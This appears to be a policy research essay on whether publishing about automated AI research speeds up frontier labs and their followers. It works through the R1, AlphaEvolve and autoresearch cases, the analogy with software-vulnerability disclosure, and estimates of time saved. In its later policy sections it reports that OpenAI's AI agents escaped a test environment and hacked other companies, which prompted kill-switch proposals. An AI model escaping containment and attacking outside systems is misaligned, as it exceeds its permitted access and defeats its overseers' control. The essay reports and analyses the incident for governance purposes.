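Anything closer to a full reproduction takes much longer. Eight days after R1 came out, the AI company Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had kept back. Open-R1 took until late May, about four months, to match one of the small models that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. Reproducing a published method can therefore take four days or four months, depending on what counts as reproducing it.

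Unusually, we also have some evidence about counterfactual possession here, because another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a detailed report on a similarly trained reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as DeepSeek. A capable team that never saw DeepSeek's paper could have learned much of the same from Moonshot's within days. As Shevlane and Dafoe's framework predicts, weaker teams gained more from DeepSeek than capable ones did, because they couldn't have trained such a model themselves and Moonshot didn't release its own.

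R1 also produced the clearest sign of a leader reacting to a follower. A week after its release, Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. But Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so the model may have arrived on schedule. Bringing forward a release is also much easier than bringing forward the research behind it. Altman was also responding to a rival product that was then at the top of the app charts, and an explanation of how R1 worked wouldn't have put it there.

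### AlphaEvolve and its copies

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025. The system uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each changed version automatically, and bases further changes on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important operation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google published a paper explaining the system but did not release the code.

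Six days later, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open version. It came within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 26 circles into a square. There is strong evidence that the paper enabled this copy, since Sharma said it did and built OpenEvolve to the paper's description. Others might have built something similar without the paper, because Google had published a simpler ancestor, FunSearch, in December 2023. But nobody had released a comparable system in the 17 months between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

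Sharma's copy of AlphaEvolve doesn't show that anybody's research went faster. Sharma could tell when the copy was working by comparing its score with the one AlphaEvolve had reached, but someone with a new problem has no such target. Google also had its own training code to improve and an enormous number of chips to run it on. A 1% saving is worth millions of dollars to Google but almost nothing to someone with a single graphics card.

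When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it had already been using one of the system's discoveries, a better way of assigning jobs to its computers, for more than a year. The method's existence had therefore been secret for at least a year, but outsiders had a basic version less than a week after Google described it. Most of their delay came from Google's decision about when to publish. A journalist who explained the paper a month later could hardly have sped up those copies.

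### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, published a small program called autoresearch. It gives an AI agent a file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise, and repeats this all night (Karpathy, 2026). The release is unusual in covering every row of the table of things a reader can learn. It showed that the loop works, came with an argument for why it matters, and included the instructions and code.

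*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger, though still small, model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the agent on a company model and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments in one night.

People quickly copied Karpathy's autoresearch code. *Karpathy's autoresearch Lets AI Agents Conduct Machine Learning Research While You Sleep* (2026) reports about 200 forks, or personal copies of the code, within days, including one for Apple computers. Verdent (2026), a company that sells AI coding tools, reports 9,600 forks by April 3. But anyone can make a fork with one click and never open it. When OSS Insight, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 7,594 forks, only seven people had contributed to the main project.

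There is less evidence of actual research gains. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes one logged run of 10.5 hours that improved the small model's score by 2.82%, mainly by having it process less text at each training step. The agent also found a flaw in the training code that skilled people had overlooked for months. The five-minute limit tunes a model to the chip it runs on, so such gains often won't carry over to other machines. People are also more likely to post about successful overnight runs than about those that found nothing.

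The best-documented improvement came from the startup Recursive. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published in June, reports that the company's own system beat the best result on the autoresearch task, reaching the same quality 1.3 times as fast. Recursive existed before Karpathy's release and had its own method, so autoresearch served it more as a public test than as a source of ideas. But *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* lists several later systems that build on autoresearch or cite it, including one that adds a second loop to change how the first one searches.

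The leading labs probably didn't learn much. Karpathy wrote that "all LLM frontier labs will do this", and acknowledged that their training code is far more complex. Kahn also reports that some critics said Google and Microsoft had used automated searches for better model designs for years. Kahn points out that those searches mostly relied on random changes or simulated evolution, whereas an AI agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that one of the older methods was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes its own code and learns from earlier experiments. Karpathy and the critics could both be right, since a company with a capable AI agent and years of experience in automated search would have needed little help to combine them.

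In May, about ten weeks after the release, Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining, the huge first stage of training a model. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported the move, and Fortune (2026) presented the job as a continuation of autoresearch. If the release led to the job, publishing the method helped a leading lab by bringing it a researcher rather than by teaching it anything. But Karpathy was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, and Anthropic would surely have been glad to hire him without the release.

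Even a real gain of this size saves little time if others would soon have found it. Suppose a leader could use what it learned from autoresearch to shorten its whole research programme by 11%, but would have worked this out on its own a month later. By the formula for a method that speeds up work without being essential to it, the leader would finish about three days sooner. This estimate is generous because the 11% comes from a toy model.

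### People and money, or copies

At first sight, the cases fall into two groups: explanations, which seem to take effect slowly by attracting people and money, and methods and code, which other people copy within days.

| Publication | What followed | Likely without it | Evidence that it changed what readers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings about superintelligence, to 2014 | Funding for DeepMind; founding of OpenAI | Similar companies, perhaps years later | Moderate |
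| *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, July 2020 | Google and DeepMind build larger models | The same, because of GPT-3 | Weak |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | A fund worth over $1.5 billion | A smaller fund, with research much the same | Moderate for the money, weak for research |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The US vice president reads it | The same policy | Weak |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview after 69 days | A similar model, probably later | Moderate |
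| R1, January 2025 | A miniature copy after 4 days | Copies of Moonshot's method soon afterwards | Strong for copying, weak for the leader's research |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | An open version after 6 days | Something similar, perhaps months later | Strong for copying |
| autoresearch, March 2026 | About 200 forks within days | Similar programs by other people | Strong for copying, moderate for small research gains |

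Some of this pattern comes from how we look for effects. A copy of a program has a date and usually names the original, but a person who changes careers after reading an essay leaves no record unless they become famous and someone asks them about it years later. For example, *AI 2027* could have led 50 good students to choose automated research for their doctorates without anyone knowing yet.

The groups also overlap, since Autoresearch was code but helped to attract money. Recursive used its record on Karpathy's task and two other records to show what its system could do, and Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* cites those records when announcing a deal for computing power. A widely recognised public test makes it easier for a follower to prove its ability, though Amazon would have wanted some other evidence if the task hadn't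 existed. Leaders can also use such tests. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that OpenAI evaluated one of its models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Releasing a model might even make it harder for competitors to raise money. In October 2022, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board that the company should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that anyone could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email that Willison reproduces. OpenAI released no such model at the time, so we don't know whether it would have had these effects.

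Quick copying is also a poor measure of progress. Prime Intellect ran 18 AI models on the speedrun for up to eight days at a time and was still not strongly convinced that the methods the models found would scale up to real training. Copies of R1 and AlphaEvolve multiplied within a week, but none of the first copies did anything their originals couldn't. The copies show that the knowledge reached people who could use it, the first step in any knowledge effect, but they don't show how many months it saved those people.

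Hindsight distorts the record of explanations more than the record of methods. Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* get credit because DeepMind and OpenAI succeeded, and people rarely ask the founders of failed companies what they were reading. For every text that seems to have launched a company, there are presumably hundreds that didn't. Jones's post had little visible effect, and it is in the record only because commenters happened to ask whether it was dangerous. Most warnings are probably more like Jones's post than like *Superintelligence*.

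None of these cases has a control group. The closest substitute is a comparison between o1, whose recipe OpenAI withheld, and R1, whose recipe DeepSeek published. A strong company needed 69 days to preview a rival to o1, while the Berkeley group needed four days to build a toy version of R1. Part of that difference comes from the published recipe and part from a toy version being easier to build than a rival, and two cases are too few to tell how much each contributed.

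*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) avoids this problem by using AI agents as the readers. For each of 19 successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, it gives an agent the code for the previous record. In some runs, the agent also gets a description of the improvement, which ranges from an outline of the program to something like a research paper. The same agent can attempt the same task with and without the explanation. Even with the descriptions, the best agents of 2025 recovered less than half of the speedup that people had achieved. The agents of 2026 are much better, and Recursive's system has since set a record on the speedrun, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. An agent that can find an improvement unaided has less to gain from reading about it, but it can also use a published description much faster than the agents of 2025 could.

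## What carries over from software flaws to AI research

In 2019, people on both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of the model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, who later launched Recursive Superintelligence, at first criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team at Salesforce published one, he agreed that they carried dangers but said that, as in security research, this was a reason to publish.

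Shevlane and Dafoe tell this story in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* because they doubt that arguments borrowed from software security work for AI. The evidence on software flaws may not carry over either, and could overstate or understate how much a publication speeds up AI research.

### Whether anyone can install a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, provided the software's maker has had time to write a patch. Writing one often takes only weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, because finding flaws is usually easier than making scientific discoveries.

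Other fields lack a remedy as convenient as a software patch. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is even harder to defend against, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

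Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse of AI to be more like the locks than like software, because it often exploits ordinary habits instead of mistakes in code. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone relied on people recognising each other by voice, and no update can stop people doing this. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, and the software would flag some real callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

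They were studying deliberate misuse, not the pace of research, but their point about patches also applies here and may even be stronger. Installing a patch makes a user safer whatever other users do, while a developer that slows down alone still faces whatever its rivals build. The frontier employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), likewise describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

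The software studies probably understate the effect of publishing an AI method. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, attacks that started sooner also ended sooner, perhaps because users protected themselves. If nobody can protect themselves against an AI method, its use would start sooner without also ending sooner.

Shevlane and Dafoe's point that few outsiders could have had a paper's original insight carries over less well. When the worry is about pace, the readers who matter most are AI researchers, who are much more likely to have had the idea already.

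### Developers as attackers and defenders

A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the maker without telling attackers. In AI, the people working on safety and the people working on capabilities are often at the same company and read the same papers. Telling a leading lab about a method before anyone else would warn its safety team, but it would also teach the method to the developer best able to use it. Coordinated disclosure therefore has no good equivalent in AI, so the finding that it delays attacks on software can't be applied there.

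On the other hand, AI developers, unlike attackers, can use a faster way of doing research to work on safety. The Institute for Progress bases its version of "pacing" on this possibility. A company that crossed a risk threshold would move staff and chips from its riskiest automated research to safety work or new applications. The think tank also lists concentrated power among the risks of automated research, so someone could welcome a text that helps a follower keep up with the leader. In a study that counts attacks, every extra use of a flaw counts as harm. If we judged extra AI research the same way, we would overstate its harm, even if the study were a good guide to speed.

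### Precise flaws and broad directions

A CVE record identifies a specific defect in a program, whereas "use AI to do AI research" is a direction in which thousands of people could work for years. Someone who accepts that direction still has almost all of the work to do, so the rise in attacks after a flaw becomes public overstates how quickly readers would respond to a general explanation. It is a better guide to how quickly they would respond to a paper that tests ten methods and reports which one worked, because such a paper, like a CVE record, gives them something specific to work on.

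A broad research direction stays useful for longer than most software flaws, which lose their value as users patch them. A company that decided in 2026 to automate its research could still be acting on that decision in 2030. Software studies that follow attacks for a year or two would miss most of an effect that lasted that long.

Acting on published information also takes far more resources in AI research than in software attacks. Anyone with a laptop can run a published exploit. Toner and colleagues expect that once AI does most of the research, computing power will largely determine how much an organisation can speed it up, since more chips allow it to run more automated researchers or run them faster. Most people who read even a complete recipe for automating AI research could therefore do very little with it. This is probably the biggest reason to think that the software evidence overstates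 the response to publication, at least when measured by the number of readers who act. That measure is incomplete, because the few who can act have far more influence than a single attacker.

AI agents may reduce staff costs, because a small team can give them coding work that it would once have had to hire people to do. But the team still needs chips, and it needs more of them if it runs many agents.

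### Attacks stop, but research builds on itself

An attack on one computer doesn't usually make the next attack easier, but a better AI model can help build the next one. One might therefore expect a month saved today to grow into several months saved later.

The time a publication saves doesn't necessarily grow as AI research speeds up. Suppose the speed of a team's research depends only on how far it has already got. If a publication puts the team one month ahead, it will reach every later stage one month early, however fast progress becomes. The time saved may even shrink if new chips arrive on a fixed schedule, because the team will reach the next stage before it has the chips to make full use of it.

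But a month may matter more if AI progress speeds up. Gaining a month makes a team about 6% more capable than it would otherwise have been if capabilities double every year, and about 41% more capable if they double every two months. The software evidence is therefore no worse a guide to how many months readers save, but it understates how much those months could matter during a rapid acceleration.

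### What could serve as a patch

Government oversight, law, outside evaluation or public pressure might do for AI research what patches do for software, but so far none of them is nearly as effective. According to the frontier employees' letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, including for models they use only internally. The Institute for Progress points out that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to report that its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that SB 53 provides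 no way to check whether companies keep their promises, and doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. In this respect, these laws resemble CVE records, which publicize software flaws but don't fix them.

Outside evaluation is also limited. METR's review of Anthropic gave the public its best estimate yet of how much AI speeds up research, but METR had no power to slow anything down.

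Several members of Congress want to go further, and one bill is the clearest sign that explanations have had some influence. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the hack, so that incident can't have prompted it. Someone had presumably explained the idea to its drafters, though possibly in a private briefing rather than a public text.

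One public explanation has also influenced later policy proposals. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues published a list of signs that AI research is becoming more automated. In August, the Institute for Progress built on that work in its own list of what companies should disclose. The documented influence is only from one think tank to another, and neither list has become law.

Other proposals followed the hack so closely that the hack probably mattered more than any explanation. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill that would ban AI models from improving themselves until federal safeguards exist and would place independent auditors inside every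 frontier lab. Khanna based it on talks with the safety nonprofits METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Palisade Research, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Unlike a kill switch, a ban on self-improvement isn't an obvious response to an escaped model. The hack may have created the demand for a law, but people who had spent years explaining self-improving AI influenced what Khanna put in his bill.

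Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations gives a public text more credit. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names a mid-September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the most immediate cause of the public debate that followed. The essay called for deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve, and Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. But Martin also credits the Hugging Face hack, a report on people trying to use Claude for bioweapons research, and the cumulative effect of many warnings. Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Amodei also runs one of the companies he was writing about, which is true of very few people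 who write about AI.

Later that month, 22 leaders and ministers, most of them European, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They ask for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution. They cite recent incidents and warnings from scientists and executives, but don't mention automated research. Nobody from the United States or China signed. The same week, the US rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

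Demands specifically about automated research have come mainly from groups already campaigning about AI. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) targeted a single company.

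There is moderate evidence that explanations influenced what politicians and campaigners asked for, but hardly any that they slowed research. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training its models, but the reason was the hack.

### The case for silence and the fear of secrecy

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic ask others to stop publishing ideas about AI, including most safety research. They think making a very capable AI system safe is much harder than building one, and that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe. They conclude that a published idea will tend to help capabilities work more than safety work, whatever its author intended.

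They apply the same reasoning to ideas that are already public. Many capable people have heard of an idea without giving it much thought, and another article may lead them to consider it seriously. Warning readers that the idea is dangerous doesn't help, because they also learn that it is powerful, as Zawahiri's message about biological weapons shows. They also reject the excuse that one text will have little effect, because even a small effect in the wrong direction is harmful.

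They are right that small harms count, but small benefits count too. Their argument is most convincing for a new method, which helps developers directly and is of almost no use to legislators. It is weaker for a text that explains to legislators what the leading developers have already announced.

Other people are more afraid of an acceleration that outsiders can't see. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents would have fewer employees who could leak information, and it could monitor every agent and erase the agents' memories. It could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. From outside, a data centre running research agents looks much like one serving customers, and an employee who raised the alarm might sound like another person exaggerating what AI can do.

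This kind of secrecy faces obstacles, since the company would still have to raise a great deal of money and foreign intelligence services might find out. But Toner and colleagues also think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. They call companies' current disclosures patchy. Companies have little reason to collect some of the most useful figures, may regard others as trade secrets, and may publish selectively to attract investors.

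An outsider's article can help people recognise a hidden acceleration in AI research, though it can't reveal one. Readers who know that a company might keep its best model for internal research will see why a growing gap between its internal and public models is worth reporting.

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much more about how they automate research. It thinks rivals would gain little, because most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical figures. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, and the think tank makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. It also worries that an alarmed public could push politicians into badly designed measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Explaining the research clearly could reduce that risk, but an explanation that only frightens people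 could increase it.

The disagreement depends heavily on whether outsiders could use what they learn to slow or oversee automated research. If they could, silence would make them less likely to try. Otherwise, explaining the research to the public would bring the risks of publication with few of the benefits.

### An estimate for three texts

Published material on automated AI research can take at least three forms. A policy explainer describes the research and what Congress could do about it. One example is *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. A technical survey collects published ways of organising research agents and ranks them by their results. A code release lets anyone download a working research agent.

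The table applies the time-saved formula to a leader and to a follower with capable staff and plenty of chips. For the explainer, the first input is the chance that the reader isn't yet pursuing automated research, and the third is how long the reader would otherwise take to start. E marks a range with some evidence, and J marks a judgement.

| Text and reader | Chance it doesn't already know | Chance it acts on the text | Months until it would have got there anyway | Expected time saved | Midpoint |
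| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer, leader | 0.001–0.01 (E) | 0.01–0.1 (J) | 1–6 (J) | 26 seconds to 4 hours | 11 minutes |
| Explainer, follower | 0.05–0.4 (J) | 0.01–0.1 (J) | 1–6 (J) | 22 minutes to 7 days | 8 hours |
| Survey, leader | 0.05–0.3 (J) | 0.2–0.5 (J) | 0.25–2 (J) | 2 hours to 9 days | 20 hours |
| Survey, follower | 0.3–0.8 (J) | 0.2–0.6 (J) | 1–6 (E) | 2 days to 2.9 months | 13 days |
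| Code, leader | 0.02–0.1 (E) | 0.05–0.3 (J) | 0.1–1 (J) | 4 minutes to 22 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Code, follower | 0.2–0.6 (J) | 0.1–0.5 (J) | 0.2–4 (E) | 3 hours to 5 weeks | 2 days |

The midpoint is the square root of the lowest estimate times the highest, which suits ranges this wide.

Only four of the 18 ranges have any supporting evidence, and it is thin. The leading developers have announced their goals and already use research agents, so they probably have little to learn from an explainer or somebody else's code. Without OpenAI's method, DeepSeek took 69 days to preview a rival to o1 and 130 days to release it, which suggests a delay of one to six months for the survey. For the code, the range runs from six days, the time it took to copy AlphaEvolve, to about four months, the time Open-R1 needed.

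At the midpoint, the survey saves the follower more time than the code does. A capable team can write its own agent fairly quickly, but it may need months of experiments to learn which methods work. A weaker team would probably gain more from the code, but it would have too few chips to change much.

The highest figures are almost certainly too high, because they assume that the same follower would need a long time to find a method and would be very likely to use it. The formula also assumes that the reader can make no progress without the method. If the method only makes research 1.38 times as fast, the survey's midpoint for the follower falls from 13 days to about three and a half.

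The most important input depends on the text. For the code, it is the delay until the follower would have built its own agent. Changing only that delay multiplies the answer by 20, compared with five for the chance that the follower acts and three for the chance that it doesn't already know. The delay also matters most for the survey. For the explainer, the chance that a single text persuades the follower matters slightly more than the other inputs. Nobody has measured this chance, but most social media trials did not find an effect on citations, which is a reason to suspect that it is near the bottom of the range.

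Publishing could also make an international agreement more likely. Suppose the agreement would delay a dangerous milestone by three months. At the midpoint of the range, the explainer brings the leader's arrival forward by 11 minutes, so it would be worth publishing if it raised the chance of the agreement by more than about one in 12,000. At the top of the range, that threshold is one in 500. The survey's threshold is about one in 110 at its midpoint, and the survey is less likely to interest the people who would negotiate an agreement.

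This comparison doesn't account for the follower getting closer to the leader, or for the leader trying to speed up in response. If the leader were two years from the milestone, working only about 0.1% faster would have as large an effect as the survey has directly.

### What an author can change

Reducing detail makes the most difference. If the survey left out the ranking and explained only what research agents do, the follower's expected saving would fall from 13 days towards the explainer's 8 hours at the midpoint. But readers would find the survey's claims harder to check, and other researchers would lose the part they most wanted. Policy readers would lose much less, because a legislator needs to know how uncertain METR's estimate is but doesn't need the prompts that make an agent work better.

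Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who publish risky work put extra effort into material that helps defenders. For automated AI research, that could mean explaining which signs of acceleration outsiders should look for.

Waiting to publish also reduces the time a follower can save. If a follower would find a method in four months anyway, publishing it after three can save at most one month. Someone who finds a software flaw can wait for the patch before publishing, but an author writing about AI has no similar event to wait for. The delay could make the text useless to a legislator who has to vote on a bill next week.

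An author can instead choose a smaller audience. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. The survey's author could similarly publish the general findings and give the ranking only to a government institute and a few safety researchers. The ranking might still leak, and everyone else would have to trust those people's reading of the evidence. Independent researchers without the right contacts would lose the most.

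Private review before publication can catch a passage that seems harmless to the author but would be new to a developer. However, many of the best-informed reviewers work for the leading labs, so a lab could learn the method from the review. These reviewers might also want to remove passages that embarrass their employer. A reviewer at a university or a nonprofit evaluator has less reason to do that, but may not know which methods the labs have already tried. Review might also delay the text by a few weeks, and readers usually can't tell what a reviewer took out or why.
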